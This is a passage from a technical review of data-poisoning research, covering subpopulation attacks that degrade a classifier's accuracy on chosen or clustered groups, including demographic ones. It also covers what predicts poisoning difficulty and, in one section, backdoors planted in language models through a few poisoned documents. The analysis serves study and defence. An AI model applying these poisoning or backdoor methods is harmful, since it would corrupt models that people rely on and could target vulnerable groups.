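An earlier attack on green cars is harder to classify. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) tried to make an image classifier label green cars as birds. They attacked federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. CIFAR-10 had 30 suitable images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the attacker 27 and kept three for testing, then measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of those three. Jagielski and colleagues are therefore not quite right to write that the attack was not designed to generalise and that nobody evaluated it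 on held-out green cars, although the test covered only three cars. The attacker also sent the server a manipulated model. When the attacker took part in a single round and only poisoned its own data, the attack failed.

### Choosing the group

Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who can add examples to the training set but can't change existing ones or alter any input at test time. The attacker never sees the victim's training data and works from auxiliary data, which can be used to get a filter function in two ways.

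FeatureMatch uses annotations, such as a person's age or the colour of a car. The attacker picks a combination of values, and the filter function returns 1 for every example that has it. In a table like UCI Adult, the annotations can be columns of the data, so "Black women whose education ended with high school" is a valid group. For photos, someone has to supply the annotations. The victim's model doesn't need them as input. For example, the attacker can select faces by age and race even if the model classifies gender from pixels alone.

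ClusterMatch needs no annotations and looks for groups that a network already treats as similar:

1. Train a surrogate network on the auxiliary data.
2. Run each auxiliary example through the network and record its features in the last layer before the output.
3. Compress these features to ten numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the examples differ most.
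4. Sort the examples into 100 clusters with k-means. This method assigns each example to the nearest of 100 centres, moves every centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats.
5. Choose one cluster to attack.

To decide whether a new input belongs to the group, the filter function computes the input's features in the same way and finds the nearest centre $\mu_j$:

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \arg\min_j \lVert P(f(x)) - \mu_j\rVert = t$$

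Here $f$ is the surrogate's feature extractor, $P$ is the compression step and $t$ is the index of the chosen cluster. This rule applies to any input, unlike a list of files.

Jagielski and colleagues clustered CIFAR-10 images at six depths of a small convolutional network and found that the choice of layer affected the damage. Target damage averaged 32.7 percentage points across the five worst-hit clusters when the features came from the last layer, compared with 18.7 points when the raw inputs were clustered. Varying the number of clusters between 50 and 400 made little difference. Too few clusters make the groups so large that an attack may noticeably lower overall accuracy, while with 400 some groups had no members in the test set.

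In exchange for this damage, the attacker gives up some control over which group is harmed. On a dataset of faces, one cluster consisted mostly of older white men, with a few exceptions. Another mixed bearded men with men who had darker skin, and possibly some white men in poor light. An attacker who wants to harm a particular group may therefore find no cluster that matches it, but one with looser aims can target whichever cluster is most vulnerable. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to disrupt a self-driving car's recognition of street signs and doesn't mind which signs it misreads.

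They call this attacker black-box. Severi and Oprea (2021), in *Poisoning attacks*, lecture notes on the paper, call it "gray-box" because in most of the experiments the attacker knew the victim's architecture and used it to find the clusters.

### Making the poison

The basic attack flips the labels of auxiliary examples that belong to the group. Jagielski and colleagues use the same wrong label for the whole group, choosing the one that gives the highest loss on the poisoned examples. With two classes, there is only one wrong label. The inputs are unaltered, so their features don't reveal the attack, but it is not a clean-label attack because a person who checked the labels could spot the mistake.

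Label flipping doesn't explicitly limit collateral damage, so the attack relies on the filter function for that. If the group is distinct enough, the model can learn the wrong label for it without changing its predictions on other inputs.

If the inputs have continuous features, as images do, the attacker can also adjust the poisoned examples. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on auxiliary members of the group, labelled the way the attacker wants the model to label them, and let $g_p$ be the gradient on the poison. Gradient optimisation starts from label-flipped images and takes 50 steps to increase

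$$\langle g_a,\, g_p\rangle$$

so that a training step on the poison also teaches the model the wrong label for the rest of the group. This is close to the gradient matching of Geiping and colleagues, who use the angle between the two gradients and ignore their size. The influence-function attack maximises $g_a^\top H^{-1} g_p$ instead, and computing with the matrix of second derivatives $H$ takes up nearly all of its running time.

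Jagielski and colleagues compared the three methods on ten groups of faces, adding as many poisoned examples as the group had members. When the victim trained only the last layer of a network, label flipping caused an average target damage of 8.4 points, gradient optimisation 15.5 and influence functions 38.6. The gradient attack took about 40 seconds and the influence attack 5.4 hours.

The ranking changed when the victim trained every layer. Label flipping then caused 23.5 points of damage and gradient optimisation 18.2, while the influence attack would have needed more than a day for each group. Label flipping, the simplest method, was therefore the best one available on the large network, but it may not be the best possible. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) treats random label flipping as a weak attack and uses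 stronger ones that control both features and labels.

### What the rate α measures

Jagielski and colleagues give the attacker's budget as a rate $\alpha$ relative to the group's size. If the training set contains $m$ members of the group, the attacker adds $\alpha m$ poisoned examples. At $\alpha = 2$, poisoned examples outnumber the group's clean examples two to one.

The poisoned images can be a small part of the whole dataset. A typical group in the CIFAR-10 experiments has 181 images in a training set of 25,000. At $\alpha = 2$ the attacker adds 362 images, or 1.4% of the clean training set. Someone who inspected a random sample of the data would rarely come across one, although two thirds of the labels within the group would be wrong.

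In the experiments below, some groups lost more than 20 points of accuracy at $\alpha = 0.5$, while no group fell to zero accuracy even at $\alpha = 2$. If a model instead gave every member of a group the label that most of its training examples had, an attack would do nothing with $\alpha$ below 1 and flip the entire group with $\alpha$ above 1.

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) uses the same symbol for a different attack, in which the attacker flips labels already in the training set. There, $\alpha$ is the ratio of flipped to honest examples after the attack, so the attacker changes $\alpha m/(1+\alpha)$ labels in a group of $m$. For a group of 300 at $\alpha = 2$, the attacker flips 200 labels and leaves 100 honest ones, whereas the attack of Jagielski and colleagues would leave all 300 and add 600 poisoned examples. The ratio is the same, but the addition attack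 needs three times as many poisoned examples, while the flipping attack needs write access to the victim's data.

A subpopulation can also be an entire class. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), the attacker flipped the labels of 48 trucks, or 0.5% of the training set, to make a model classify trucks as cars. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so this was roughly one truck in six, yet the model classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the attack. This is odd because misclassifying nearly all trucks should lower accuracy by almost 3 points, unless accuracy on the other classes rose or the test set had a smaller share of trucks.

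### Results on four datasets

For the 2021 experiments, Jagielski and colleagues split each dataset into non-overlapping training data for the victim, auxiliary data for the attacker, and test data. The attacker found the groups and made the poison using only the auxiliary data. The researchers measured target damage only on test inputs, so the results show how well the attack generalises to unseen members of the groups. Each result is an average of three trials.

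"Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks" reports experiments on four datasets: UCI Adult, CIFAR-10, UTKFace and IMDB. For CIFAR-10, the victim and the attacker each had 25,000 training images. UTKFace is a collection of face photos, which the model classified by gender. After children under 15 were removed, each side had 7,000 photos. IMDB consists of film reviews, which the model classified as positive or negative, and each side had 12,500.

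On UCI Adult, the victim trained a network with ten hidden units. For each of the other datasets, Jagielski and colleagues tested a small and a large option. On CIFAR-10, the small option was a convolutional network trained from scratch, and the large one was VGG-16, an image classifier with about 134 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned in every layer. On UTKFace, the victim trained either the last layer of VGG-16 or all of it. On IMDB, the victim trained either the last block and classifier of BERT, a pretrained language model, or all its blocks.

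The table shows target damage in percentage points for ClusterMatch with label flipping. Each cell gives the damage to the worst-hit group, then the averages for the five and ten worst-hit groups.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy (%) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCI Adult, small network | 83.7 | 33.3 / 19.1 / 12.1 | 37.5 / 34.3 / 24.0 | 66.7 / 36.7 / 22.4 |
| UTKFace, last layer | 84.6 | 22.2 / 9.4 / 7.3 | 22.2 / 13.2 / 12.8 | 55.6 / 33.5 / 29.4 |
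| UTKFace, all layers | 96.3 | 28.6 / 24.4 / 21.8 | 50.0 / 38.5 / 32.9 | 45.5 / 43.2 / 40.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.3 | 23.6 / 16.3 / 13.6 | 34.8 / 32.7 / 29.7 | 53.5 / 48.0 / 41.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 86.3 | 42.6 / 29.4 / 20.6 | 73.8 / 61.6 / 51.8 | 74.2 / 62.7 / 51.1 |
| IMDB, last block | 88.9 | 3.8 / 1.4 / 1.0 | 4.9 / 2.9 / 1.8 | 20.3 / 6.1 / 3.6 |
| IMDB, all blocks | 91.3 | 5.1 / 3.5 / 2.4 | 20.4 / 12.9 / 8.0 | 50.6 / 30.3 / 20.6 |

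The attack did the most damage to the fine-tuned VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. At $\alpha = 1$, accuracy on the five worst-hit groups fell by an average of 61.6 points, and each attack used poison equal to about 0.7% of the clean training set. Doubling the poison added almost nothing to the damage. Indiscriminate attacks on CIFAR-10 had needed 3% poison to lower ResNet-18's accuracy by 14 points, though that drop was across the whole test set.

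The film reviews were much harder to poison. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the five worst-hit groups lost 3.5 points with the fully trained BERT and 1.4 points with the version in which only the last block was trained. For that second version, even $\alpha = 2$ produced an average loss of 6.1 points, most of it from one group. Because BERT takes a long time to train, Jagielski and colleagues attacked only a sample of clusters, on which the model had low, medium or high confidence, and they may have missed some that were more vulnerable.

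All these figures are for the worst-hit groups, not typical ones. For most of the datasets the attacker had up to 100 clusters, and the table covers only the ten that were hit worst. Jagielski and colleagues also ranked the groups by the damage measured on the test set, which a real attacker couldn't do. An attacker could test the attack on auxiliary data and pick the worst-hit group, but the real attack might damage that group less.

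Ranking groups this way also exaggerates the damage when the groups are small. The worst-hit cluster on the last-layer UTKFace model lost 22.2, 22.2 and 55.6 points at the three rates. These losses match two ninths, two ninths and five ninths, which suggests that the test set held very few of the cluster's members. In groups that small, a few borderline faces can determine which group ranks worst. The average losses over ten groups are more reliable, and they are still large on CIFAR-10 and UTKFace.

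### Damage outside the group

At $\alpha = 1$, average collateral damage for the five worst-hit groups ranged from −0.29 points on the smaller IMDB model to 2.9 points on the fully trained UTKFace model. The negative figure means the model became slightly more accurate on the other data. The poison is unlikely to have caused that improvement, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably variation between training runs. On both CIFAR-10 models and on UCI Adult, the damage was 1.3 or 1.4 points.

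Collateral damage is much smaller than a target damage of 40 or 60 points, but it applies to far more inputs, so it can cause more errors in total. The five UTKFace groups averaged 38 members in the training set, so each would have about 33 among the 6,054 test photos. A target damage of 38.5 points is then about 13 extra errors inside the group, and collateral damage of 2.9 points is about 175 extra errors outside it. The same calculation for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 gives about 45 errors inside and 129 outside.

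The attack was therefore selective when measured by error rates, but not when measured by the number of errors. Whether this matters depends on the attacker. An attacker who wants to ruin a service for one group succeeds if that group can no longer use it, and may not care about scattered errors elsewhere. On UTKFace, however, the error rate outside the group nearly doubled, because the clean model misclassified only 3.7% of faces.

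Reported collateral damage is lower for attackers with more access. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes malware inside the victim's training infrastructure that flips the labels of one cluster during the last two passes through the data. The trained model then assigns the attacker's label to almost the whole cluster, with collateral damage of at most 0.7%.

### Clusters against annotated groups

Jagielski and colleagues ran FeatureMatch on UCI Adult, defining groups by education, race and gender, and on the last-layer UTKFace model, defining groups by race and age. At $\alpha = 2$, the five worst-hit groups lost an average of 19.5 points of accuracy on UCI Adult and 19.2 on UTKFace. ClusterMatch caused losses of 36.7 points on UCI Adult and 33.5 on UTKFace.

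Across two datasets, three rates and three ways of averaging, ClusterMatch won 13 of 18 comparisons, lost four and tied one. Three of the losses were for the single worst-hit group, where chance has the most influence.

On UTKFace the comparison also favours ClusterMatch simply because it has more groups. Five categories of race and four of age allow at most 20 annotated groups, and the worst five of 100 clusters will tend to look worse than the worst five of 20. The 2019 experiment on UCI Adult was fairer, because Jagielski and colleagues had 31 clusters and 35 annotated groups after removing those that were very large or very small. At $\alpha = 1$ the six worst-hit clusters lost an average of 42.7 points, compared with 16.9 for the six worst-hit annotated groups. This supports the idea that a model can get a tight cluster wrong more easily than a group that people defined for other purposes.

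### Small and large models

On each dataset with two models, the larger model lost more accuracy. At $\alpha = 1$, the average loss for the five worst-hit groups was 13.2 points with the smaller model and 38.5 with the larger on UTKFace, 32.7 and 61.6 on CIFAR-10, and 2.9 and 12.9 on IMDB. The larger models were also more accurate on clean data, so they had more to lose, but those differences are far too small to explain the larger losses. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn boundaries specific to each subpopulation.

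The experiments can't separate the effect of model size from that of training method, however. The small CIFAR-10 network started from random weights and VGG-16 from pretrained ones. On UTKFace, the two models were the same network and differed only in how many layers the victim trained. In their lecture notes, Severi and Oprea are more cautious than the paper and say that several other factors make it hard to draw conclusions about model size. Gupta and colleagues later compared models of similar design but different sizes and also found the larger ones more vulnerable.

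### Harm to demographic groups

FeatureMatch lets an attacker target people by race, age or gender. Jagielski and colleagues present some of their results as a proof of concept that poisoning can make a model unfair. On UCI Adult, an attack at $\alpha = 2$ lowered accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. On UTKFace, the easiest group to attack was people over 60 in a category that included Latino and Middle Eastern faces. Accuracy for this group fell from 100% to 60%, while it fell 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45.

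The first UTKFace result is weaker than it looks because the group lost exactly 40 points at all three poisoning rates, as would happen if the test set contained only five such people and the model always got two of them wrong. The result still shows that an attack on a demographic group can work when the model receives only pixels. The network must have learned features related to age and race, although it was trained to predict gender.

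In 2019 Jagielski and colleagues took their results on UCI Adult as a sign that the dataset was biased towards white men and against women. Of the six annotated groups that suffered most from the attack, five consisted of white men with little education, whose predicted incomes rose, and one of highly educated white women, whose predicted incomes fell. But label flipping pushes any group away from its usual label, so a successful attack on poorly educated people of any race would raise their predicted income. The direction of the errors is therefore little evidence of bias. The choice of groups might be better evidence, but the experiment excluded any with fewer than 10 or more than 100 members in the auxiliary data, which limited the groups that could appear among the six.

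### Targets from the same cluster

Clusters can also help an attacker who has a fixed list of targets. Jagielski and colleagues took two existing targeted attacks and changed only how they chose the targets.

The first test repeated Koh and Liang's dog experiment with photos of different dogs. It used ten sets of 30 randomly chosen photos and ten sets of 30 photos from the same cluster, and attacked each set through a single training image. The best attack of each kind flipped all 30 predictions. The five best attacks of each kind flipped an average of 60% of predictions for clustered targets and 24% for random ones. Successful attacks on clustered targets also needed fewer steps, 250 compared with 380, which cut the time from about 45 minutes to 30.

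The second test used gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images, 24 sets of 30 clustered targets and 24 sets of 30 random ones. Both kinds of set came from a single class. The attack succeeded on 13.4% of clustered targets and 7.2% of random ones. Both rates are far below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reached with the same number of poisoned images, but they used all 500 on one target, while this test had fewer than 17 per target.

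The gain from targeting clusters came entirely from the most successful attacks. The best attack on a cluster flipped 95.1% of its targets, compared with 30.0% for the best attack on a random set. The ten best attacks of each kind averaged 26.4% and 11.4%. The other 14 attacks of each kind work out to an average of about 4% for both clustered and random targets. An attacker who can choose among clusters can look for the vulnerable ones, but one who has to hit particular inputs gains nothing if those inputs lie in a resistant cluster.

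## Why some subpopulations are easier to poison than others

Jagielski and colleagues gave every group the same rate of poison and found that some groups lost far more accuracy than others. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans turned the measurement round. They fixed the damage and measured how much poison it took to cause it. A group's attack difficulty is

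$$\frac{|D_p|}{|D|}$$

where $D$ is the clean training set and $D_p$ is the smallest poisoned set that makes the model misclassify at least half of the group. On a training set of 2,000 examples, a difficulty of 0.05 means 100 poisoned examples. For a group with 50 members that would be a rate of $\alpha = 2$, and for one with 200 members a rate of 0.5.

Rose and colleagues required the model to misclassify only half of a subpopulation, because a few outliers often determined the result when they required it to misclassify every member. They also excluded subpopulations where the clean model already misclassified half the members, since attacking these takes no poison.

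Nobody can check every possible poisoned set, so the experiments estimate difficulty from the smallest set that an attack found. A weak attack makes a group look harder to poison than it is, so Rose and colleagues didn't rely on random label flipping.

### Steering the victim towards a chosen model

They mainly used an attack that Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) had developed in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. The attacker first finds a target model $\theta_p$ that already misclassifies the group, for instance by training on the clean data plus many copies of examples with flipped labels. The budget doesn't matter at this stage, because these examples never reach the victim. The attacker then looks for a smaller set of poison that leads the victim to a similar model:

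1. Train a model $\theta_t$ on the clean data and the poison collected so far.
2. Find the example $(x, y)$ for which $\ell(x,y;\theta_t) - \ell(x,y;\theta_p)$ is largest.
3. Add it to the poison and return to step 1, until the model gets enough of the group wrong.

Step 2 picks an example that the target model fits well and the current model fits badly, so training on it moves the current model towards the target model.

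Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that this works for convex losses with suitable regularisation, provided that some training data could produce the target model. After $T$ poisoned points, the largest remaining gap in step 2 is at most

$$\frac{R(T) + L(\theta_p) - L(\theta_c)}{\gamma\, T}$$

where $L$ is the total loss on the clean training data, $\theta_c$ is the clean model and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the task and the target. $R(T)$ grows only about as fast as the logarithm of $T$, so the gap shrinks towards zero. It shrinks sooner if the target model's loss on the clean data is close to the clean model's.

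They also proved a lower limit on the poison that any attack needs to produce exactly the target model. Leaving out the regularisation terms, it is

$$|D_p| \;\ge\; \frac{L(\theta_p) - L(\theta)}{\max_{x,y}\left[\ell(x,y;\theta) - \ell(x,y;\theta_p)\right]}$$

for any other model $\theta$. The victim picks the model with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together. Suppose the target's loss on the clean data is 300 higher than that of some other model, and no single example can favour the target by more than 2. With fewer than 150 poisoned points, the other model still has the lower total, so the victim won't end up at the target.

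On the UCI Adult income data, the attack came close to this limit. For three groups of low-income people, it used 12% to 16% more points than the minimum needed to produce the same SVM, and left the SVM's accuracy on each group at 0.5% or less. Each attack needed poison equal to 12% to 14% of the clean training set. In a separate test with better target models, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues stopped the attack as soon as accuracy on a group reached zero, then gave label flipping the same number of points. Label flipping was less effective but still reduced accuracy to between 3% and 31%.

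The number of poisoned points an attack needs depends heavily on the target model. Rose and colleagues attacked one group in a synthetic dataset using two different targets, both of which misclassified the whole group. Making the victim misclassify half of the group took 87 poisoned points with the target that had the lower loss on the clean data, and 647 with the other. The attack is designed to reproduce all of the target's behavior, including errors on inputs that the attacker doesn't care about, and the clean data counteracts each of those errors.

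To avoid overestimating difficulty in this way, Rose and colleagues generated target models with error rates of 50% to 100% on the group and chose those with low loss on the clean data. They attacked with each target, then used the resulting poisoned models as targets in a second round. The second round found a smaller poisoned set for 30% of the synthetic groups but for only three of the 2,736 groups in the Adult data.

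### Groups at the edge and in the middle

The synthetic study covered 1,430 datasets with two features each, so that the researchers could plot the attacks. They varied the distance between the two classes and the share of labels assigned at random. In each dataset they made 16 clusters and treated the negative examples in each cluster as a subpopulation. A linear SVM trained on clean data already misclassified at least half of the examples in each of 9,591 subpopulations, which left 12,317 to attack.

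Nearly all groups were easy to poison if the classes overlapped or many labels were random. In one such dataset, the hardest of the four groups that Rose and colleagues illustrated took 70 poisoned points for 2,000 clean ones, a difficulty of 3.5%. Their earlier interactive article, *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (2022), includes an extreme case in which every label was random. The training set had 1,037 negative points and 963 positive ones, and the clean model labelled everything negative because of this majority of 74, so changing its predictions doesn't take much poison.

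This result is partly due to how difficulty is defined. All errors on the group count, including those the clean model makes, so a group with 45% error before the attack needs only another five percentage points to reach 50%.

Groups differed much more in how hard they were to poison when the classes were well separated. In one such dataset, difficulty ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% across the four groups illustrated. Difficulty depended on where a group lay relative to the rest of the data. Groups at the edge of their class were easy to separate from it, while groups in the middle were harder to poison because correctly labelled points surrounded them. In the interactive article, one attack on a central group took more than 800 poisoned points.

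### What predicts difficulty

Rose and colleagues tested four possible predictors across the synthetic groups: the group's size, the clean model's accuracy on it, the clean model's loss on it, and the loss difference

$$L(\theta_p) - L(\theta_c)$$

for the best available target model that gets at least half of the group wrong. Only the loss difference had a strong correlation with difficulty.

Accuracy and loss on the group mostly show how far its members lie from the boundary. Jagielski and colleagues suggested that groups close to the boundary, on which the model has low confidence, may be easier to attack. But a group close to the boundary can still be surrounded by other points, and then the model can't misclassify the group without misclassifying its neighbours too. Rose and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of similar size in the same dataset, at about the same distance from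 the boundary. The clean model classified both perfectly, but one took twice as much poison to attack as the other.

The size of a subpopulation didn't predict how hard it was to poison, which is more surprising, since a group twice as large might be expected to need twice as much poison. A linear model has one boundary for all the data, so the attacker has to outweigh every point that the boundary crosses as it moves, including points outside the targeted group. A large group at the edge of the data can therefore need less poison than a small one in the middle.

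The loss difference measures this resistance directly. It also appears in both formulas above, so one would expect the correlation from theory. Some of the correlation may come from the method, because both numbers are computed from the same candidate target models. If the search misses a good target for some group, the group's loss difference and its estimated difficulty will both be too high. Computing the loss difference also requires finding a target model first, so a description of the group is not enough to determine it.

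### Demographic groups in the census data

Rose and colleagues then attacked groups in UCI Adult, which has 57 features after preprocessing. They used FeatureMatch to define groups by up to three attributes, such as occupation, sex and education, and kept only the low-income people in each group. The attacker wanted the model to predict high incomes for them. The attack required at least one poisoned point for 2,736 of the 4,338 groups.

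Difficulty again varied widely, and the loss difference was again the only one of the four measures that predicted it well. In the interactive article, an attack on people who had never married needed 1,490 poisoned points, while one on divorced craft and repair workers needed 281. The clean model had classified both groups perfectly.

The researchers also looked for a predictor that someone could compute without a target model. They used ambient positivity, the share of people with high incomes among everyone who has the group's attributes. If many people with the same job and education earn a lot, clean data already pulls the model towards the attacker's label. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, those with higher ambient positivity tended to be easier to poison. But groups with nearly the same ambient positivity, between 0.2 and 0.3, differed widely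 in difficulty.

Subpopulations with similar descriptions can differ widely in how hard they are to poison. Two groups of female clerical workers were similar in size and differed only in relationship status, and the clean model classified both perfectly. The group recorded as "not in family" had a difficulty of 0.07, and the group recorded as "unmarried" had a difficulty of 0.02. With 15,682 training examples, that is about 1,100 poisoned points against 310. An attacker or defender who guessed from the attributes alone could easily choose the wrong group to target or protect. Xu and colleagues had more success using clean training runs to predict difficulty for single images, though not on every dataset.

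All these difficulties are upper estimates, because a better attack might need less poison. For most groups, the attack used close to the lower limit of points for at least one of the target models tried. Further reductions would therefore have to come mainly from better target models, and the example of 87 and 647 points shows how large those reductions can be. Some of the gap between the two groups of clerical workers could exist because the attack used a better target model for one group than for the other.

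The study also covers only linear SVMs. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues had tried their attack on a small neural network that distinguished the digits 1 and 7, with all the 1s as the target group. At first, accuracy on the 1s fell by less than 2% even with poison equal to about half of the clean training set. The attack beat label flipping once they restricted the poison to real images with wrong labels, but its success varied greatly with the network's random starting weights.

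### Larger models

A central group is hard to poison in a linear model, mainly because the decision boundary can't bend around it. A more flexible model's boundary can, so the model might learn the wrong label for the group and still classify its neighbours correctly.

Jagielski and colleagues studied the extreme case, a locally dependent learner, which treats each subpopulation separately. It gives every member of a subpopulation the most common label among that subpopulation's training examples, so an attacker only has to add enough poisoned examples to make a different label the most common. If a training set of $n$ examples consists of $k$ subpopulations, the smallest has at most $n/k$ members, and they proved that an attack of at most that size will change the learned model more than half of the time. For 25,000 examples and 100 subpopulations, that is at most 250 poisoned examples.

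In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta and colleagues relaxed this condition. They call a learner $\delta$-local if the distribution of its predictions on any training example differs by at most $\delta$ from the distribution across the example's subpopulation. With $\delta = 0$, the learner is completely local, and flipping more than half of a subpopulation's labels is enough to poison it. They expect larger models to have a smaller $\delta$ because larger models memorise more. Their theorem covers only $\delta = 0$ and doesn't include model size, so the evidence linking size to vulnerability is experimental.

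They ran 1,626 of these attacks, flipping the labels of training examples in groups defined by annotations. On Adult, they compared logistic regression with neural networks of different depths and widths. On CivilComments, four versions of BERT predicted whether an online comment was toxic. On CelebA, three ResNets with 11 to 45 million parameters predicted gender from celebrity photos. The table shows the percentage increase in average target damage from the smallest model to the largest.

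| Dataset | Models | α = 1 | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | Logistic regression and small networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | BERT Tiny to DistilBERT | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 | 0% | 22% |

These results support the 2021 finding that larger models lose more accuracy, and they are better evidence for it because the models differ less in other ways. The models still differ in more than size, however. DistilBERT is a compressed copy of a larger model, and the Adult figures may partly reflect the change from a linear model to a nonlinear one. The three ResNets, which are the most alike, show the smallest effect.

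The results also depended strongly on the group, which the averages don't show. For example, nontoxic comments about Buddhists made up 314 of the 269,037 training comments. At $\alpha = 2$, BERT Tiny lost 2 points of accuracy on this group and BERT Medium lost 82. For the largest groups, the damage differed between models by only about 2 points on CivilComments and 1 point on CelebA. The smallest groups were hard to poison with any model, with average damage of about 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA.

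Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups were easier to poison, while Rose and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. These results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues use more poison on larger groups, whereas Rose and colleagues measure attack difficulty by the total amount of poison needed. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments at $\alpha = 2$, the attacker flips about 209 labels in a group of 314 and about 3,694 in a group of 5,541.

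### Memorising rare examples

Both theories of local learners build on work by Vitaly Feldman, who argued in 2020 that models need to memorise rare examples to perform well. Large datasets contain many unusual subpopulations, and some appear only once in the training data. A model that does not memorise that one example will probably get other members of the subpopulation wrong.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang measured memorisation by training models with and without an example. The score for example $i$ is

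$$\Pr\left[A(D)(x_i)=y_i\right] - \Pr\left[A(D\setminus\{i\})(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

where the probability is over the randomness of training. If models label a strange photo correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.75. *APEX* (2026), a paper on probing neural networks, notes that high scores tend to belong to atypical examples, which may be either valid but rare or simply mislabelled.

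If a model learns about a rare group from a handful of examples, a handful of wrong labels could teach it the wrong answer for the whole group. But the model might instead memorise each wrong label as an isolated exception, which would not affect unseen members of the group. Gupta and colleagues' results for the smallest groups look more like the second outcome. They conclude that underrepresented groups are at particular risk from larger models. However, their evidence for this comes from groups like the 314 comments, which were rare but numerous enough for the poison to generalise.

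They didn't measure memorisation scores for their groups, so they haven't shown that memorisation caused the damage. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* also links atypical examples to poisoning. However, the main result it describes is about privacy. An attacker who poisons less than 0.1% of the training data can extract more information about the rest.

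### Evidence from backdoors in language models

Most other tests of model size have used backdoors in language models. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misclassify text containing a trigger phrase. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested whether poison could teach models secret responses, and found a stronger effect at 1.4 billion parameters than at 135 million.

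In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) also found that larger models learned bad behaviour from poisoned data faster on average. Gemma-2 models were a likely exception, with larger versions less vulnerable than smaller ones, so size alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is, even to backdoors.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Success was similar at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so poisoning them took a much smaller share of the training data. A backdoor trigger rarely occurs in clean text, however, so few clean examples counteract the poison. Clean examples from a subpopulation do appear in the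 training data, and their number normally grows with the dataset, so there is no reason to assume that a fixed number of poisoned examples would also be enough for a subpopulation attack.

Limiting what a model can learn also has different effects on different attacks. Low-rank adaptation fine-tunes a large model by training a small number of added parameters. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness Against Training-Time Attacks?*, found that it resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning but was more vulnerable to indiscriminate poisoning. The experiments on MNIST and on subpopulations fit this pattern: indiscriminate attacks reduced accuracy more in logistic regression than in neural networks, while subpopulation attacks did more damage to larger networks. A flexible model can fit poison in one region without changing its predictions elsewhere,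 so the poison harms the group in that region but has little effect on overall accuracy.

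## What access each attack needs

Attacks that look equally strong in experiments can require very different access. Five kinds matter most: the training data, the model's architecture and weights, the labels, the future test input, and the share of the data the attacker controls.

The table compares one attack for each goal: the 2012 attack on SVMs by Biggio and colleagues (indiscriminate), the feature-collision attack by Shafahi and colleagues against a victim that trains only the last layer (targeted), and ClusterMatch with label flipping by Jagielski and colleagues (subpopulation). For contrast, the last row is a language model backdoor from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

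| Goal and attack | Training data | Architecture and weights | Labels | Future test input | Poison added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indiscriminate: SVM attack, 2012 | Knows all of it | Knows the algorithm, so can compute the weights | Chooses them | Needs only typical examples | 1 image to 100 |
| Targeted: feature collision, 2018 | Doesn't know it | Knows both | Doesn't control them | Needs the exact image | 1 image to 1,800 |
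| Subpopulation: ClusterMatch, 2021 | Doesn't know it, but has an auxiliary set of the same size | Knows the architecture only | Chooses them | Needs only similar examples | About 180 images to 25,000 |
| Backdoor: gibberish trigger, 2025 | Doesn't know it | Knows neither | Writes the whole document | Must get the trigger into it | 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the text for the largest model |

Each later attack gave up one kind of access and relied on another. The 2012 attacker knew the victim's training set. The 2018 attacker didn't, but knew the model's weights and had the exact image to be misclassified. The 2021 attacker knew neither the training set nor the weights, but had auxiliary data as large as the training set and could choose the poisoned points' labels, which the 2018 attacker couldn't.

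Attacks from other years don't fit a trend either. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues misled a spam filter just by sending it email. In 2022 and 2023 Lu and colleagues gave their attacker the victim's architecture and clean training data, much as Biggio and colleagues had done a decade earlier. The access researchers assume seems to depend mostly on whether they wanted to measure the worst case or to find out what an outsider could do.

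In Jagielski and colleagues' own comparison, only the subpopulation attack has all three properties they list: it needs no knowledge of the training set, works on unmodified inputs and generalises to unseen ones. But they didn't compare control over labels, which their attacker needs and a clean-label attacker doesn't. They also listed Koh and Liang's attack as working without the training data, although elsewhere in the paper they say it assumes full knowledge of that data.

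The auxiliary data is a substantial requirement. Jagielski and colleagues defend it by arguing that many datasets are public, and suggest that a good generative model might replace it. That is plausible for photos of cars, but less so for a bank's customer records. The attack also needs a lot of this data. At $\alpha = 2$ it adds two poisoned examples for every clean member of the group, but an auxiliary set the size of the training set has only about one example per clean member, so the attacker would have to reuse some.

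### When the attacker doesn't know the architecture

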